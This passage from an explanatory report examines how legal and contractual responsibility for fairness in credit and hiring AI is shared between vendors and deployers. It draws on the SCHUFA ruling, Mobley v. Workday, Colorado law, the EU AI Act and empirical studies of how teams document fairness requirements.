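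A scoring company's duties can therefore depend on its customers' behaviour. Suppose one lender refuses 98% of people with low scores, while another refuses 55% after looking at their files. The same score probably counts as a decision at the first lender but not at the second. The CJEU didn't set a percentage, so the company can't be sure when its score counts as a decision. The company could require lenders to report how often they depart from its scores.

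The ruling may not cover every vendor. SCHUFA kept its own records on people and calculated scores for many customers, whereas a vendor that runs a model only on the bank's data and instructions could argue that the decision is entirely the bank's. The applicant would then know to ask the bank, but the bank would need enough information from the vendor to answer her.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its software. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One of these tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low".

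US employment discrimination law mainly concerns employers, so the court first had to decide whether it could apply to Workday, a software company. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated traditional hiring functions to Workday's tools, which took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

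That order also let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that employers used its tools differently. Lin replied that the applicants shared the question of whether the tools disadvantaged older people, however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. At that stage Mobley only had to make plausible allegations, without proving them.

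Lin ruled on further claims in June 2026, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment history as a proxy for disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies discriminating and says it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

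More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse that request and to break up the group bringing the age claim, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

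Workday's arguments show how hard it can be to prove what a vendor's software did. The company says that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the people who joined the age claim. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the company handed over contain no ages.

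Workday also says that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the tools were harmless, because most applications fail at any employer. The useful comparison is between older and younger applicants' success rates, with and without the tools.

A buyer can prevent some of this uncertainty by recording, for every applicant, whether the software produced a score, which version produced it and which settings were on. These records would help both an applicant who suffered discrimination and a vendor whose tool played no part.

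### Getting a requirement across a company boundary

The vendor's instructions for use are requirements on the bank. If the vendor states in them that the model is unsuitable for self-employed applicants, the bank needs a rule such as "The loan system shall refer every self-employed applicant to a loan officer and shall not show the officer an estimated risk." The bank then has to include the extra referrals when it calculates how far the officers' approval rates may differ.

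Requirements on the vendor have to go into the contract. The contract also needs to bring together what the two companies know. The bank has made only 40 loans to seasonal farm workers, so one or two defaults would tell it very little. But if all 60 lenders have made 40 such loans, the vendor could examine 2,400. With a default rate of 4%, the margin of error would be about 0.8 percentage points, small enough to reveal that an average estimate of 9% was wrong. (If loan officers approved only the safest farm workers, the comparison would exaggerate the error.) The lenders would need to send only totals, not anyone's file. The contract might read:

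> Each quarter, the bank shall send the vendor the number of loans, the average estimated risk and the number of defaults for women, for men, for each age band and for each type of employment. If the combined figures from all lenders show an error above two percentage points for any group, the vendor shall correct the model within 90 days or warn every lender not to use it for that group. The vendor shall announce each new version 30 days in advance and keep the old one available until the bank has tested the new one.

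The AI Act requires deployers to tell the provider about certain risks and serious incidents. The contract can add a two-point limit or a 90-day deadline, neither of which the Act sets.

The bank can check a lot about the model without seeing inside it. It can run several thousand old applications through the vendor's system and compare the estimates with what borrowers repaid. It should keep the repayment outcomes and group labels to itself, so that the vendor can't easily tune the model to pass the test and the bank complies with Article 4a's ban on sharing sensitive data.

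Tests with matched applications don't require access to the model either. The bank can detect updates that the vendor didn't announce by rerunning the same 1,000 applications every week. If the model is a language model whose answers vary by chance, the bank would have to compare averages.

The bank can't tell from the model's outputs where the training data came from, whether the vendor trained the model with differential privacy or whether it deleted the applications afterwards. To check these things, the bank needs documents and a right to audit. An auditor whom both companies trust could examine the training records without revealing trade secrets to the bank. The GDPR already gives the bank audit rights over a processor's handling of personal data, but the bank has to negotiate any right to audit the model's fairness.

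Companies have often used contracts to move the cost of a failure to the other party. Colorado's law voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts, so the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their vendor contracts immediately. Companies may still buy insurance against such claims.

### Builder, user or both

The case for holding the vendor responsible is that it can fix a fault once for all its customers. If it paid for every unfair refusal, it would have a strong reason to test the model on farm workers before selling it. But the vendor doesn't choose the bank's thresholds or train the bank's loan officers, and lenders with no responsibility would have little reason to check how they use the model. A vendor might also protect itself by refusing to sell to lenders with unusual customers.

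Holding the user responsible reverses these incentives. The bank sees the final decisions and can change its thresholds, retrain its officers or stop using the model. US employers already face this pressure. Sellers reports that lawyers and the federal agency for employment discrimination hold them responsible for checking the tools they buy. Holding users responsible would also push vendors to improve if buyers could tell a fair model from an unfair one, but often they can't, for the reasons given in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Sixty lenders would also each have to pay for much the same tests, and the smallest might skip them.

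*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues for dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, with the company that uses the system remaining primarily responsible. Colorado has adopted a version of this for discrimination claims. If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 30% at fault and the bank 70%, the vendor's share is $30,000 and the bank's is $70,000. Both therefore have a reason to prevent further discrimination.

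Sharing responsibility also has drawbacks. Each company gains by blaming the other, and the dispute over percentages may be long and expensive. The new law doesn't itself make either company liable for the whole sum, so if the vendor went bankrupt, the applicant might lose the vendor's share unless other law let her recover it from the bank.

A vendor can also reduce its share by narrowing the uses it supports. In Colorado, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* therefore urges developers to describe intended uses clearly. Clear descriptions help buyers, but a vendor could also try to avoid liability with a long list of exclusions. Colorado's law limits this tactic, because a vendor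 that advertises its model for farm loans can't easily escape liability by excluding farm workers in the documentation. The EU's exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses has no such explicit safeguard.

Shared responsibility seems the best of the three, if the law or the contract assigns specific duties in advance. Dividing fault by percentage after harm has occurred is too late to guide testing. The bank should answer to the applicant for the whole decision, because she deals with the bank and may never learn the vendor's name. The vendor should owe the bank the documentation, warnings, testing access and corrections that only it can supply. This judgement rests on argument about incentives, since neither Colorado's law nor the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been in force long enough to show how companies respond.

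Bargaining power could still undermine this division. Cen and colleagues warn that a few companies that control scarce resources can set the terms of access for everyone else. A large bank may persuade a model supplier to accept an audit, but a small lender will probably have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. Small lenders therefore have the most to gain from rules that require suppliers to provide documentation and allow testing.

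## What teams write down and what they do

The documentation a small lender gets from a supplier may include a model's score on a fairness test but not the supplier's target score. The lender then can't tell whether a worse score would have stopped the supplier from selling the model. Other companies' documents often leave out the target too, and a company that writes one down may not act on it.

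### Which documents contain requirements

Teams write about fairness, explainability and privacy in many kinds of document, but what they write is a requirement only if a test or inspection could show that the system fails to meet it. Datasheets and model cards usually don't contain requirements, because they were designed for reporting. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the datasheet, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card.

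| Document | What it contains | Requirement or result | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Conditions that the system must meet | Requirement | Approval rates for men and women shall differ by at most five points in each repayment band |
| User story | What a user wants and why | Requirement, if it has acceptance criteria | "As a refused applicant, I want to see the data you used, so that I can find mistakes" |
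| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, whom it covers and what it suits | Result | Women received 30% of the past loans |
| Model card | A model's intended uses, limits and test results, ideally for each group | Result | The estimated risk for women is 0.6 points too high |
| System card | Tests of a whole product and its safeguards, usually before release | Result | Officers approved 15 matched files only in the group A version |
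| Impact assessment | Who could come to harm, and what the organisation plans to do about it | A prediction, with plans that can become requirements | Officers may copy the model's estimate, so the bank will train them |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | Design, data, tests, risk management and plans for monitoring | Both | The limit, the reason for it and the signed test report |

Suppose the bank's model card reports that, among past borrowers who repaid, the share with an estimated risk below 4% differs by 2.4 percentage points between men and women. If the difference rises to 6 points in the next version of the model, the bank can update the card and it will still be accurate. The result counts as a failure only because a separate requirement limits the difference to 3 points. The bank therefore needs both the card and the requirement, with a link between them.

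It also matters whether the bank sets the limit before it measures the gap. A data scientist who measures a gap of 4.8 points and then sets a limit of 5 has only described the existing model. If the bank dates each version of a requirement, an auditor can check whether the limit came before the result.

Plans in an impact assessment are easy to mistake for requirements. For example, the plan "The bank will train its loan officers" doesn't specify what the officers must be able to do after training. The bank could replace this plan with the earlier requirement that officers find at least eight of ten planted errors.

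The technical documentation required by the AI Act comes closest to combining requirements and results. Providers of high-risk systems must describe the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, and must include dated and signed test reports. But the Act lets the provider set the limits for these metrics, so even extensive documentation may contain a weak requirement.

### How often teams write requirements down

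The largest set of figures comes from an international survey that ran from January to April 2022. Of the 276 responses, the researchers used the 188 complete ones, which came from 25 countries. *Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems* (Alves, 2023) gives the fullest account of the answers about requirements. The survey asked how projects documented requirements and allowed more than one answer. Of the 171 people who responded to that question, 37% named notebooks, 36% user stories and 30% lists of requirements, while 17% said their projects didn't document requirements at all.

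Notebooks make it hard to distinguish requirements from results. A data scientist might write "gap under 5 points, OK" beneath a chart, and a colleague couldn't tell whether 5 points was an agreed limit or a passing remark.

The survey also asked which non-functional requirements typically played a critical role.

| Quality | Share of 169 respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Data quality | 70% |
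| Reliability of the model | 43% |
| Performance of the system | 41% |
| Explainability of the model | 38% |
| Privacy of the system | 13% |
| Ethics and fairness of the model | 13% |
| None considered | 11% |

The 87% of respondents who did not call fairness critical did not necessarily ignore it. Someone who predicts when machines will break down may have good reason not to call it critical. The list of answers also offered fairness only as a quality of the model and privacy only as a quality of the system, so a respondent worried about loan officers' decisions would have had no obvious answer to choose.

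Alves gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.7% to 17.0% for the share who documented nothing, which is far too narrow for 171 people. It seems to measure only the precision of the average across 1,000 resamples of the same answers. An ordinary calculation gives about 11% to 22%, but it assumes a random sample. According to *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, the researchers instead sent the survey to partner companies and shared it on social media, and most answers came from their own countries. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the AI Act, so current practice may differ.

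### What model cards leave out

Model cards can't replace requirements, but they could at least show whether anyone tested the model. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang et al., 2024) examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74% of the cards had a completed section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

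A bank that downloaded such a model would often have to do all the fairness testing itself. But many models on the site are experiments that nobody intended for lending, and some developers publish their test results in a separate paper. A completed section can also be useless to the bank if it contains only a sentence like "We evaluated the model on a test set", with no results for men and women.

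Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. If users prefer documented models, suppliers have a commercial reason to write better cards, though not necessarily to report bad results in them.

### What practitioners mean by fairness

The usual baseline for research on fairness in practice is *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), for which Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267. Researchers at the time concentrated on correcting algorithms, while practitioners focused more on collecting better data. Many practitioners also lacked the demographic data needed to compute fairness metrics. Teams often learned of a serious problem only when customers complained or journalists reported it.

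*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. The researchers didn't mention fairness in the invitation, to avoid recruiting only people who already cared about it.

Several participants confused fairness with accuracy. One gave the example of a dataset about Covid-19: "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". A credit model could pass this test and still treat women badly. If it classified 90% of 800 men correctly but only 50% of 200 women, its overall accuracy would be 82%.

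Another participant had written a fairness requirement that a model "shall consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". A tester could check this if the requirement included a measure and a threshold. It compares roads rather than people, so it would be a fairness requirement in the usual sense only if the roads served different groups of people.

Boufaied and colleagues also asked how participants recorded and tested fairness, and what happened when it competed with other goals. Some participants fell into more than one category.

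| Subject | Answers from the 26 participants |
|---|---|
| Where they documented fairness requirements | 11 on shared platforms such as Jira, 4 in dedicated documents such as ethics approvals, 3 in logs or databases, 10 nowhere official |
| How they checked fairness | 3 with fairness metrics, 11 with ordinary measures such as accuracy, 12 with little or no evaluation |
| Fairness against performance, usability or deadlines | 4 put fairness first, 6 negotiated, 16 left fairness out of the decision |
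| Fairness against missing features | 5 put fairness first or treated both equally, 2 decided case by case, 16 put features first, 3 neglected fairness entirely |

Deadlines were only one reason participants left fairness out. One participant put the deadline first and called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said their team's main concern was the model's performance. A third saw no conflict between fairness and other goals because the project had no fairness requirement. Among those who negotiated, one would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer about unresolved fairness problems, which at least lets them decide whether to use the system.

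Much of the evidence of good practice came from one data science manager with nine years' experience, who described model cards, planning templates that included fairness, and several fairness metrics. This manager was the only participant who used metrics to work out what the requirements should be.

The proportions are very uncertain. Even if the 26 participants had been a random sample, the share with no official documentation could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 57%. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited five personal contacts and found the others through an open call on LinkedIn. Only three participants worked in finance or banking. Others worked on subjects such as wireless communication and remote sensing, where fairness between people may rarely come up. The interviewers also explained fairness to participants who didn't know the term, so some later answers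 may reflect that explanation more than their usual practice.

Differences between these interviews and those from 2019 also don't show that practice has got worse. Holstein and colleagues interviewed product teams at major technology companies, whereas most participants in the later study worked in teams of four to 12 people.

Boufaied and colleagues also reviewed what organisations publish about fairness. For *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, they searched the web in July 2025 and selected 65 blog posts, reports and policy documents. They found 202 passages about managing fairness requirements during development. Of these, 55 were about training models and reducing their bias, 31 about monitoring and evaluation, and 30 about data. Only 14 were about requirements and policies, and nine about fairness testing.

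Passages on training and bias reduction appear in 23 documents, and passages on requirements and policies appear in ten. Counting passages exaggerates the difference, to almost four to one, because a long document can supply many of them. Both counts measure only what organisations choose to write about. A company might publish an article on reducing bias to attract customers while keeping its requirements confidential.

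### What researchers found in public code

People may describe their work too favourably in interviews, so it helps to look at the software itself. For *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023), Nahar, Zhang and colleagues searched more than 430,000 projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They identified 262 finished products for ordinary users that contained machine learning, then spent 10 to 15 hours examining each of 30 of these. This sample included apps for identifying plants, editing subtitles and holding video meetings.

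| Practice | Products in which the researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Tests of the ordinary software | 23 of 30 |
| Tests of the model | 8 of 30 |
| Checks on the data | 2 of 30 |
| Monitoring of the model in use | 1 of 30 |
| A model card | 1 of the 17 with their own trained models |
| A datasheet | None of those 17 |
| Responsible-AI practices, such as work on fairness or safety | None of 30 |

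The first two rows differ sharply, even though the same developers knew how to write tests and had the tools to run them. Most of the main contributors whose background the researchers could identify were software engineers, and many products had no visible data scientist. In three of the eight products with model tests, developers tested the model like ordinary code, checking that it gave an expected output for a particular input. Such a test can catch a broken update, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right for different groups.

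A lender's suppliers may not be as careless as the teams behind these products. Only five of the 30 products acted automatically on a model's predictions, and in 13 the model was an optional extra. An app that identifies plants needs less fairness testing than one that refuses loans. The researchers also chose many of the products for their size or popularity, so the sample doesn't represent all open-source software.

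Developers may also have tested their models without publishing the tests. The researchers found no training code for four of the products with their own models, so they couldn't tell whether training happened on a private computer. Nahar and colleagues suspect that concern for privacy is one reason monitoring is so rare in open-source products, since developers usually have to collect data from users' devices to monitor a model.

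Monitoring seems more common among the mostly commercial developers in the 2022 survey, but few of them monitor fairness. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, 2024) reports that fewer than 40% of models in production had any monitoring. Of the respondents, 13% said they monitored fairness and 28% monitored outputs that help people interpret the model.

### Preparing for the AI Act

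Legal duties might lead to more formal requirements. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) studied how organisations were preparing for the EU AI Act. They interviewed ten experts, half of them academics, and then surveyed 15 professionals in early 2026, when the requirements for high-risk systems were still due to apply in August.

Fourteen of the 15 respondents considered the Act at least "rather important" for their organisations or projects. Six said their organisations were trying out measures or adapting their procedures, and four said theirs were monitoring developments. Only one reported internal requirements that were fully in place and monitored. Six respondents used documented checklists, tables or wiki pages to review compliance, and another six used AI tools under set policies and recorded what the tools did. None had software that collected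 evidence of compliance automatically.

A bank with one credit model may be able to comply by completing a well-designed manual checklist at each release. Checklists become less reliable when a company has dozens of models that it retrains often, because someone has to notice each change and repeat the checks.

Seven of the 15 respondents said they spent less than ten hours a month linking legal duties to requirements and checking them. That is very little time for a task that can involve 87 requirements, but only five respondents worked on projects in high-risk contexts. Those five rated their organisations' readiness lower than the others did, at 40 out of 100 against 60. The researchers hadn't validated this score, and with such small groups one or two people could account for the difference. People who face stricter duties may also judge their preparations more harshly.

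Lai and colleagues recruited people through expert networks, mailing lists and social media, so respondents were probably more interested in the Act than most professionals, and their organisations may have been better prepared than average. But the researchers were also developing the idea of an AI tool to automate this work and asked respondents about it. People who wanted such a tool may have been more likely to take part and to complain about manual checks. The study is useful for learning how organisations prepare, but 15 people can't show how many European companies are ready.

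### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes it possible to compare a legal duty with what companies did about it. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it independently audited for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

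The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no fairness requirement, such as a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.7 for women, keep using the tool and comply with Local Law 144, although the employer might still break discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found published audits from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13.

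The other employers may still have complied with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Under the city's rules, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can argue that its recruiters treat a score as one factor among many. The publication rate among covered employers would be 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but about 9% if half did. An outsider can't tell which is closer to the truth without learning how each employer makes decisions.

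Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, enough to pass the US 80% rule. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a ratio below 0.8 had good reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it, and either way wouldn't publish its audit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential for the same reason that the students' findings were inconclusive, but borderline cases alone cannot explain such a large difference.

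The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received only two about these tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Even with a perfect helpline, the department would have missed many violations, because a candidate who receives no notice may never learn that an employer used a tool. The bank would have the same problem if it waited for refused applicants to report an approval gap. Each applicant sees only her own decision, so the bank has to look for the gap itself.

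### Why requirements go unwritten or unmet

Practitioners cite data as a difficulty more often than anything else. When Boufaied and colleagues asked what makes fairness hard to identify and apply, 12 of the 26 participants mentioned data. In the AI Act survey, nine of 15 respondents named the cost and effort of preparing data, and seven named poor coverage of subgroups. In the 2022 survey, 57% said it was difficult to align requirements with data. These complaints cover different problems. More records would help a bank that has made few loans to women, but they wouldn't help it compare ethnic groups if it doesn't know anyone's ethnicity.

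Unclear definitions of fairness are probably a bigger problem than practitioners report. Only four of the 26 participants named definitions or metrics as a challenge, yet 11 used measures such as accuracy to check fairness. People who assume that an accurate model is fair have no reason to report that fairness is hard to define.

How often people mention deadlines depends on how researchers ask. Only one of the 26 participants named time as a challenge, although several mentioned deadlines when asked about them directly. In the 2022 survey, people described 262 problems with understanding a project and its requirements, about nine of which concerned lack of time. But several people in the AI Act survey wrote that daily delivery pressure left them little capacity for compliance work. Lack of time seems to be a cause, but probably not the main one in most projects.

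These studies offer little evidence about requirements that have no owner. Only one of the 262 problems concerned the definition of roles and responsibilities. The earlier interviews about organisational roles give much stronger evidence for this cause, perhaps because the researchers asked who did what. A team is also unlikely to report that a fairness requirement has no owner if it never wrote the requirement down.

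New York's experience makes weak enforcement a plausible cause as well, but no one has compared the city with a similar one that enforced the same law strictly. Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but it is much less certain that their tools would become fairer, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Similarly, in the experiments on explanations, grading students on a policy improved their formal compliance more than the usefulness of what they wrote.

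The interviews also suggest that teams put other work ahead of fairness partly because nobody has made it a requirement. The data science manager said that teams would give fairness a low priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". A written limit might change what a team does when time runs short, but none of these studies tested that. A company with many projects could test it by giving a randomly chosen half of them a written fairness limit, then counting how many teams in each half measured the gap before release.
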